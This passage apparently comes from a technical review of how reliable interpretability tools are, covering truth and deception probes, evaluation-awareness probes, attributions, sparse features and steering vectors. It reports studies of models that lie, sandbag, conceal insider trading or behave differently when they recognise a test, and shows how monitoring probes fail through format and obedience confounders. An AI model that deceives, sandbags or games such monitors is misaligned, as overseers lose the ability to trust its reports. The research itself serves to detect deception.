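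The balanced probes did better in five of six cases, but even the best AUC is far from reliable. A balanced probe could also do well without detecting correctness. If correct answers tend to be short, for example, then a short answer followed by "True" is usually accurate, and so is a long answer followed by "False", so a probe could rely on the combination of length and the added word. The probes in the table are small neural networks, which can learn such combinations, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have done so. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

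### Text that comes before the statement

Poulis and colleagues kept the wording of each statement the same but put the question "Is the following correct?" before it. For simple facts, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the direction found without the question, and the frozen probes' AUC dropped sharply in some layers. Different versions of the question produced similar directions, so a probe trained with one version might work with another but fail without any question.

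Schouten and colleagues studied context that bears on whether a statement is true. In one of their examples, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the possible answers are December and June. The premise "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" should raise a truth probe's confidence in December and lower its confidence in June.

In Llama-2-7B, a linear probe trained without premises gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when no premise came first. The average rose to 0.78 after premises that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 after premises that contradicted it.

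But irrelevant text moved the same probe about as much. An unrelated premise shifted its output 0.90 times as much as the relevant one did, and a string of random characters shifted it 1.04 times as much. These figures measure only the size of the shift, so irrelevant text may scatter the scores without pushing them consistently in one direction. Including premises in the training data reduced the two figures to 0.58 and 0.52, which are still large because irrelevant text should have no effect.

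The directions do seem to play some part in the model's reasoning. When Schouten and colleagues shifted a premise's activations towards "false" in Llama-2-13B, the probability of the answers that premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points.

### Drift over a conversation

A long conversation can reverse a truth probe's scores. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on yes-or-no questions in Gemma-3-27B. They gave the model each question with both possible answers and recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". The margin for a question is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the other one, so it is negative when the probe scores the wrong answer higher.

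The margin turned negative after just a few lines, in which the user declared that it was "opposite day" and two sample questions were given false answers. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which one was factual. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to get a probe that this instruction would not affect.

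They then replayed two written conversations to the model, one about whether it is conscious and one about chakras in which it comes to describe itself as a god. The improved probe still worked on general science questions, but its margin turned negative on questions related to the conversation. A live conversation with the model about consciousness had a similar effect.

The model's own answers changed too.

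| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the related conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The right answers to questions about a model's consciousness are disputable, which is one reason for including the chakras conversation. The results cover only a few conversations. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3, and little changed in the 4-billion-parameter version.

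Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role while its knowledge stays the same. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings alternated with the speaker. Science fiction stories on similar themes changed the readings much less. Role-play also causes errors in other truth probes, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that one scored close to chance on personas that contradict the facts.

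Reversing the probe's output wouldn't solve the problem, because the reversed probe would be wrong about general facts. The probe's output also changes along with the model's answers, so a monitor that relied on it could label the false claims about chakras as true.

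## Do probes for deception and test awareness detect the property or the prompt format?

Developers may want to monitor a model for lying or for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it does in ordinary use, which would make the result misleading. Researchers have trained probes for both properties, but the training data usually contain a confounder. The test examples tend to have a standard format, such as a question with four lettered options, while the examples of ordinary use are chat messages. The examples of lying usually come from prompts that tell the model to lie. A probe can do well on such data by detecting only the format or the instruction.

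### How a probe learns the wrong feature

Suppose a model's activations contain a format signal of size a and a signal of size b for the property of interest, which here is whether the prompt is a test. Let f be +1 for benchmark format and −1 for casual format, and let p be +1 for a test and −1 for a real request. The activations are then

x = (a·f, b·p)

In the training data, every test has benchmark format and every real request is casual, so f always equals p. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ fits these data exactly if

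a·w₁ + b·w₂ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. The weights (1/a, 0) use only format, and (0, 1/b) use only the property. Training methods usually favour small weights, and the smallest solution, the one that minimises w₁² + w₂², is

w = (a, b) / (a² + b²)

The weights are therefore proportional to the signal sizes. A probe built from the difference between the two classes' average activations points in the same direction.

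For a real request in benchmark format, f is 1 and p is −1, so the score is

a·w₁ − b·w₂ = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

This is positive whenever a is larger than b, and the probe then classifies the request as a test. If a = 3 and b = 1, the weights are (0.3, 0.1).

| Prompt | Activations | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in benchmark format | (3, 1) | 1.0 | Test |
| Real request in casual format | (−3, −1) | −1.0 | Real request |
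| Real request in benchmark format | (3, −1) | 0.8 | Test (wrong) |
| Test in casual format | (−3, 1) | −0.8 | Real request (wrong) |

The probe correctly classifies the kinds of prompt it was trained on but is wrong whenever format and property conflict. The activations contain the property in all four cases, and a probe with weights (0, 1) would classify every prompt correctly. The trained probe therefore fails because it relies on format, even though the model represents the property. The same algebra explains why some truth probes reverse on negated statements.

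In this example, one conflicting prompt in the training data would force the weights to be (0, 1). Real activations are noisy, so a real probe needs many such prompts.

### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, collected all four kinds of prompt and trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tests in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard sets of exam-style questions. The real requests in casual format came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. A language model rewrote ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems to produce the real requests in benchmark format. The tests in casual format were opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.

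A standard probe was trained only on benchmark-format tests and casual requests. A second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation, using activations from layer 24.

| Prompts | Source | Standard training | Crossed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
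| Tests, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's errors match what the derivation predicts when the format signal is larger, and they were nearly the same at every layer tested. The probe responded to the structure of a benchmark question, not to length or formal language. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets, and the probe flagged almost none of the casual requests even after they were rewritten in an academic tone.

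Devbunova concludes that crossed training lets the probe learn the context itself. The evidence for this is weaker, because each kind of prompt has its own source, and the crossed probe could have learned to recognise MuTual and to tell original exam questions from machine-written ones. A linear probe can usually separate four distinct clusters under any labelling when the activations have thousands of dimensions. The crossed probe's test prompts came from the same four clusters as its training prompts, so testing on them doesn't rule this out.

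The perfect score on MuTual probably comes from detecting the dataset, since the opening line of an everyday dialogue contains little to suggest a test. AdvBench and HarmBench do test models, by checking whether they refuse harmful requests, yet neither probe flagged any of their 920 prompts as evaluations. The model may not recognise these prompts as tests, but the crossed probe clearly doesn't detect tests in general. A better check would be to train the probe on some sources and evaluate it on others not used in training.

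### Matched prompts and surface controls

Another way to remove the confounder is to train on pairs of prompts that have the same format. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). In one pair, both prompts contained a question about whether the model was aware of being evaluated, but one ended with the answer "Yes" and the other with "No". The probe direction was the average difference in activations between the two prompts in each pair.

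The probe had an AUC of 0.816 on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which includes both test questions and real user requests. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had found a meaningful feature.

The classes differ in more than length and special characters. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on the words in the same 400 prompts, without model activations, and it reached an AUC of 0.993. Words like "choice" and "would" indicated a test, and words like "write" and "message" indicated a real request. The classifier was trained on labelled prompts similar to the ones it was tested on, and the probe was not, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a probe whose direction overlaps even slightly with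 multiple-choice format could score well on this test set. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured, and that it could classify real users' maths questions as tests.

The result also depends on how the researcher words the matched training pairs. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them to make 36 contrasts around identical task text. Probes trained on the same contrast but different tasks had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Probes trained on different contrasts had an average similarity of only 0.37, where 0 means perpendicular directions.

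The choice of wording could reverse a conclusion about scale. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the contrast, and was positive for 21 of the 36 contrasts. Four models are very few for a correlation, but two other model families also showed correlations of both signs. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings, if the models differ as much as published results suggest.

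Noël also tested meaningless directions, made by randomly choosing which member of each training pair to label as the evaluation. They scored 70% to 116% as high as the published probes for the same models. The score in these studies is the largest distance above or below an AUC of 0.5 at any layer, so a meaningless probe has dozens of chances to score well. A control with a single random direction at one layer, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, doesn't account for this.

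Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 matched pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models they studied, the probe separated questions in an honesty benchmark from real user requests with an AUC above 0.7 at its best layer.

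They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe because its training pairs match in style, length and topic. This is a good reason to think the direction is related to evaluation, but the test prompts differ in all three respects. A model might associate the words "AI evaluator" with benchmark questions, for example, so the direction could include some of the format signal. The large format difference between the test sets would then raise the AUC. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUC was below 0.5, which means the probe ranked the classes the wrong way round.

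### Format as the model's own cue

These studies label each prompt by whether it really is a test, but a probe for evaluation awareness should detect whether the model believes it is one, and the model can be mistaken. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct believes that a rewritten user request is a test, a probe that classifies the request as a test has correctly detected that belief, even though the label counts the result as an error.

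Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave the prompts from Devbunova to 32 models and asked them to identify the tests. The best model had an AUC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491. It correctly identified more than 90% of the tests in benchmark format, but it also labelled almost all of the real requests in that format as tests. Its answers followed format much as the standard probe did, so some of the probe's apparent errors may reflect the model's own mistakes.

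Format also appears in the reasons small models give for their answers. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and give their reasons. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and more of the reasons involved the prompt's inferred purpose or a known benchmark. A model's stated reasons may not match its computation, but the trend suggests that format is sometimes part of how a model recognises a test.

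To judge a probe for test awareness, researchers need to know whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. Asking the model changes the prompt and may itself suggest a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, avoided this problem by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated. They also trained it not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They could then label each prompt by whether the symbol appeared.

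The model wrote § on 99.7% of MMLU questions and 14.8% of real user requests. Format may explain some of this gap, because the second stage of training used only benchmark prompts on which the model had written the symbol and user requests on which it had not. But the system prompt also affected the rate. On HarmBench, the model wrote § on 5.0% of prompts by default and 94.3% when told in the system prompt that the conversation was an evaluation. When told that it was not, the model wrote § on less than 1% of prompts in nearly every dataset.

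Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether probes could predict the symbol from activations before the model wrote its answer. Four probes built from contrasting prompts, including one from the Hua and colleagues paper that Heidari and colleagues drew on, had median AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four datasets. Six others were built from examples of the original model's reasoning, and the best had a median of 0.661. Two newer methods for reading activations were also unreliable.

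One high score came from the prompt format. The probe based on the work of Hua and colleagues had an AUC of 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but was close to chance on the other three datasets. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

Despite the low scores, the model must have some internal signal that determines whether it writes the symbol. The probes may have missed this signal because it forms only late in the response, or because they came from the original model and the extra training moved the signal to a different direction.

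### Lie detectors and obedience

Format is a problem for deception probes too. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on a model's lies about geography, and it separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUC of 1.0. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so testing on new topics did not remove the confounder. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

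*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested for confounders like this one. The researchers collected 8,916 responses from Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The study counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, so sincere role-play counts as lying.

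In these data the system prompt reveals the label, because only the personas say false things. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the persona's system prompt, so that a probe had to distinguish them in the same context.

Three further tests set truth against something that usually goes with it:

- **Likelihood:** a game rewards wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer the more likely continuation.
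- **Persona belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but is free to say otherwise.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

The study evaluated eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The table gives AUCs for five of them and for the study's own probe in Llama-3.3-70B.

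| What the probe trained on | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
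| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The study's own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three confounder tests in this model. They failed the compliance test most often, and the only one that passed it ranked every pair in the wrong order on the persona belief test. In an ordinary conversation, a model that answers truthfully is also doing what the user wants. A probe trained on such examples can learn to detect obedience instead of truthfulness, and will then classify an obedient lie as honest.

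Results on the original prompts did not predict these failures well. The "Did you lie?" probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. In Gemma-4-31B, the probe passed all three confounder tests with AUCs of at least 0.99 but reached only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so a confounder that the study didn't test must be responsible.

The researchers trained their own probe on simple facts and on what they call forced-opposite questions. In one, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes", labelled honest, and "No", labelled deceptive. Here the true answer disobeys the instruction and is also unlikely, because the model assigns a high probability to the answer it was told to give.

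The researchers built up this probe in steps, starting from an earlier truth probe, which shows what each change contributed.

| Version | Same persona prompt | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier truth probe | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end of the turn | 0.898 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

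Most of the improvement on personas came from reading the activations at the end-of-turn marker instead of at the last word of the statement. The forced-opposite questions fixed the compliance failure.

The perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, since the new training data separate truth from obedience. The persona results are better evidence that the probe generalises, because its training data contain no personas. However, the probe did worst on personas from fictional worlds. In Gemma-3-27B, its AUC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.693 with the shared persona prompt. The researchers expect that other confounders remain.

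### When a truth probe inverts

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can make a truth probe score far below chance on a deceptive model. Such a score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, and their meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter the model will write.

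On ally trials, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for them must add up to 1.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 for the true value from the same activations, so the truth was still recoverable.

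Ordinary validation can miss large differences between probes. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, one truth probe was trained on ally trials under one system prompt, and a second on ally trials under another. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials under the first prompt, but their AUCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. A researcher who trains a new probe for every prompt could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. When Jayabahu kept one probe fixed across 14 system prompts, its AUC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

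Aliasing doesn't always lead to inversion, since the training labels are also consistent with a probe that detects the truth. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, and their ally-trained probes still detected the truth, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

The recovery of the truth is limited evidence. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to compare two numbers to work out the value. A probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it was reading the result of a computation. However, no model lied reliably in that version.

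A probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. When Jayabahu pushed the lying Gemma model's activations along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Selecting directions that transfer

Training on both kinds of trial requires labelled examples of the model lying, and developers may have none if nobody has caught the model lying. They would then have to train on some other kind of deception and hope that the probe transfers. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to improve this transfer by restricting which directions in the activations the probe could use.

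In the earlier example, deleting the format coordinate from (a·f, b·p) would leave the probe only the property to detect, even if the training data contained no conflicting prompts. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions to delete. Yoo and Skapars split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most, and looked for a subset that carries information about deception but not about the surface features of the training set.

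One deception probe was trained on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. It was then tested on reports that conceal insider trading and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
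| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labelled target examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the activations contain enough information to detect both kinds of deception. The third row shows that a probe trained only on role-play can use much of that information if it has the right components, but choosing those components required labelled examples of the target.

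The method in the second row needs no target data. A language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast between them, and rated how likely that contrast was to hold in other settings. Using the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. Choosing the 19 components with the most variance worked much worse on insider trading, so the gain doesn't come only from using fewer directions.

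A probe restricted to the components that the role-play probe relied on most generally transferred no better than one that used all the activations, as the derivation would predict if the strongest signals in the role-play data were specific to role-play. On a third test, in which the model denies the insider trading when asked about it, the ordinary probe already had an AUC of 0.874, and selecting components made little difference. All these results come from one model and one training set.

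## Are attributions, sparse features and steering vectors more stable than circuits?

Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, are often more stable than circuits. Two vectors built from different samples can point in almost the same direction, although even a stable vector can change the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on many prompts. There is less reason to think input attributions and sparse features are more stable than circuits, because both can change considerably when one word changes.

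### Input attributions

An attribution for an image, which scores its pixels, can change dramatically while the model's prediction stays the same, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They searched for tiny changes to the pixels that would have this effect. If I(x) is the attribution for image x and D measures the difference between two attributions, the search looks for the change δ that maximises

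D(I(x), I(x + δ))

subject to two conditions: no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε, and the predicted label stays the same. The search succeeded against three widely used attribution methods, with changes that people could not see.

Many attribution methods use gradients, which can change abruptly even where the output barely changes. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two inputs. If the inputs are 1.01 and 1.00, the output is 1.01, and a gradient-based method attributes it entirely to the first input. Swapping the two values leaves the output at 1.01, but the method now attributes it entirely to the second input. Both attributions correctly identify the input that the output is sensitive to at that point, but neither describes what the network does in general.

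Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the worst cases, so their results don't show how often ordinary changes cause this problem. For language models, *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the most important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. The models are old, and ten prompts is a very small sample. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that attributions in small BERT-type models shift after paraphrasing, even when the predicted label stays the same.

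*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested attribution on a more practical task, finding the parts of a conversation that led a model to respond unsafely. The researchers paraphrased each of the user's messages and left the model's replies unchanged. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of relevant parts it finds with the share of its choices that are right, fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for whole messages but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for shorter spans of text. The stability of an attribution can therefore depend on the size of the units it scores.

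Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that much of this instability comes from repetition. If a prompt states a fact twice, a small rewording can shift credit from one statement to the other without changing the output. They propose scoring each part of the prompt, Cᵢ, by how much information it gives about the output T that the other parts don't:

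score of Cᵢ ∝ I(Cᵢ; T | all other parts)

Repeating a sentence no longer increases its importance score, but it can now reduce the score to zero. Suppose a prompt says that a meeting is on Friday, and the model uses this to answer a question. If the user repeats the sentence, each copy is redundant given the other, so both score zero even though the model still needs one of them.

The paper states this result for exact duplicates, but it also states that adding redundant text never changes the scores of the original parts. These claims contradict each other, because adding a copy of the Friday sentence reduces the original's score to zero.

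### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features, and researchers usually label each feature by reading the text that activates it most strongly. A monitor that relies on these labels needs the same features to activate when a user rewords an idea slightly.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tests how stable sparse autoencoder features are in Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B. A language model wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.49 to 0.58. This is close to the average of 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found for circuits from bootstrapped datasets, but the comparison is loose because changing one word in a text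 is different from resampling a dataset.

The strongest features were much more stable. Li and colleagues also selected features with the highest or lowest activations on each text, and no synonym switched any of them on or off, so the turnover must come mainly from weaker features. A monitor based on a few strong features could be fairly robust to synonyms, but one based on all active features would receive a different pattern after almost every edit.

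Deliberate attacks changed the features much more. When Li and colleagues searched for the single token that would change them most, only about 20% to 30% of the top features in Gemma-2 9B remained. Li and colleagues could also switch off about 90% of the individual features they targeted.

They argue that the model's own activations barely changed, so the autoencoder must be the fragile part. Their evidence is that linear probes for broad properties, such as whether a text was harmful, had miss rates at most 4.5 percentage points higher on the altered texts. However, a probe for one broad property can keep working while much else in the activations changes. Replacing one token can also change what a text means, and then some features should change. The synonym test is better evidence of fragility because it keeps the meaning nearly the same.

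These experiments test whether features fire, but not whether their labels remain accurate. A feature labelled "legal contracts" might stay active after a rewording because it actually responds to formal language. To test the label, researchers could write one description of the feature from the original texts and another from the paraphrases, then check whether each description predicts when the feature fires on the other set.

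### Attribution graphs and consensus

An attribution graph traces how features combine to produce one output token on one prompt. Anthropic researchers including Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey introduced the current version in 2025. Their method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder, a network that approximates the blocks' outputs using sparse features. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and error terms for what the transcoder misses. Its edges are the direct effects of one node on another. The full graph is huge, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that account for most of the influence on the output.

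Each graph is evidence about only one prompt. Li and colleagues consider it likely, but didn't test, that replacing a word with a synonym changes transcoder features as much as autoencoder features. If it does, the graph for a reworded prompt could have many different nodes. Researchers would need to compare graphs across prompts to find out which parts recur, much as Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez combine circuit scores over paraphrases of one query.

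*CIRCUS* addresses a different source of instability, the choice of pruning thresholds. It computes one full graph for a prompt, prunes it under several settings, and gives each edge a stability score equal to the fraction of pruned graphs that contain it. The consensus graph keeps only the edges that appear in every pruned graph. The table shows results for one prompt with three settings. "Influence" in the table is the share of the full graph's influence on the output that the remaining edges carry.

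| Graph | Edges | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest pruned graph | 625 | 0.78 |
| Middle pruned graph | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Largest pruned graph | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Consensus of all three | 625 | 0.78 |
| The 625 most influential edges from any of the three | 625 | 0.73 |

The consensus graph is about 40 times smaller than the largest graph and keeps most of its influence. But it has exactly the same size and influence as the smallest graph, which suggests that it is the smallest graph. The overlaps confirm this. If each graph contained the next smaller one, the Jaccard indices would be 625/25,478, 625/6,917 and 6,917/25,478, or 0.025, 0.09 and 0.27. The paper reports a range of 0.025 to 0.27 and a mean of 0.13, which match. In this run, a researcher who used only the setting that prunes most would have got the same result without any consensus. (The 70-fold difference in influence between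 the most and least stable edges, mentioned earlier, also comes from this run with three settings, not from the one with 25.)

With 25 settings, the consensus shrank to 180 edges with an influence of 0.72. This is smaller than the 625-edge graph, so the consensus probably removed some edges that a single setting would have kept.

Agreement among pruning settings is also weak evidence that an edge is real, because all the pruned graphs come from the same attribution run. If the transcoder misrepresents an MLP block and gives an edge too much influence, every setting may keep that edge. Suppose three methods each wrongly include an edge 10% of the time. All three would include it 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if they shared the same error. The pruning settings are closer to the second case. Using several transcoders would make the errors less similar,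 but the paper leaves this to future work.

A patching experiment gives more independent evidence. It set half of the model's activations to zero, then restored those at the layers and token positions of the consensus nodes. On 17 of 20 prompts, this raised the right answer's logit more than restoring matched control positions did. When the experiment replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of zeros, the consensus positions did better on only 13 of 20, which could easily be chance. The test restores all the activations at a position, so it can't confirm that the particular features or edges in the graph matter.

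### Why averaging makes steering vectors stable

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) measured the stability of a circuit and of the steering vectors built from it.

1. Run the model on prompts that show the target behaviour, such as toxic text, and on contrast prompts that don't.
2. Link two sparse features in neighbouring autoencoder layers if they are active on the same prompt and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1.
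3. Keep the 30 links that are most specific to the target prompts. These links are the edges of the circuit.
4. In each layer, average the directions of all the linked features to get a steering vector.
5. Add a multiple of each vector to the residual stream while the model writes.

Researchers built circuits in Gemma-2 2B from two random samples of prompts. For toxicity, the two circuits shared 26 of their 30 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.77), and the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. For sycophancy, in which a model agrees with whatever the user believes, the circuits shared 22 of their 30 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.58), and the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

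Averaging explains how the vectors can agree more than the edges. A different edge can connect features that are already in the circuit, which leaves the average unchanged. Even when the features change, the new ones may point in a similar direction to the old ones. Suppose two vectors are each the average of n feature directions of length 1, with s directions in common, and any two different directions have a cosine similarity of ρ. The similarity between the two vectors is then

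cosine = (s + (n² − s)ρ) / (n + n(n − 1)ρ)

The table shows the result for 30 features.

| Similarity between different features (ρ) | Vectors that share 22 features | Vectors that share no features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

When the features are unrelated, the vectors are only as similar as their lists of features. But if the features share a small component, averaging preserves it and partly cancels their differences, so two vectors can be very similar without having any features in common. A stable vector is therefore poor evidence that the circuit behind it is stable. The shared component could also be something other than the target behaviour, such as prompt format.

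In another experiment, Saadatinia and colleagues found less stability when they compared several new circuits and vectors with those from their original data. In the first three rows below, only the contrast prompts changed. The effect is the average drop in the toxicity or sycophancy score after steering.

| New data | Toxicity: edge overlap | Vector cosine | Effect | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Vector cosine | Effect |
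|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast prompts of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text as contrast | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| General web text as contrast | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |
| Target and contrast prompts both redrawn | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |

The original data gave effects of 0.167 for toxicity and 0.070 for sycophancy. The toxicity vectors kept much of their effect even when almost all the edges changed. For sycophancy, drawing new contrast prompts of the same kind removed most of the effect. Using Wikipedia or web text instead removed all of it, probably because those texts lack the multiple-choice format of the sycophancy prompts.

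The last row appears to use the same two samples that had agreed closely with each other, since the effects are identical. For sycophancy, their vectors had a similarity of 0.97 to each other but averaged only 0.77 with the original vector. The two samples came from the same fixed pools of prompts and may have shared many prompts, which would make their vectors look more stable than vectors from independent samples.

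### When a stable vector doesn't work

Many steering vectors come from a simpler method called contrastive activation addition. For each question x, the researcher records the model's activations after an answer that shows the target behaviour (y⁺) and after one that doesn't (y⁻). The vector is the average difference:

v = mean of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. Vectors built from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Yet adding the vector made the target answer less likely relative to the other answer on about a third of test prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

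These results are compatible because an average can be stable even when individual examples differ widely. Suppose each example's difference is the true average, of length 1, plus an unrelated component of length 2 that points in a random direction. A single difference then has a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + 4), or 0.45, with the true average. If we average 250 differences, the random parts mostly cancel and the similarity rises to 1/√(1 + 4/250), or 0.99, although the individual examples are no more alike.

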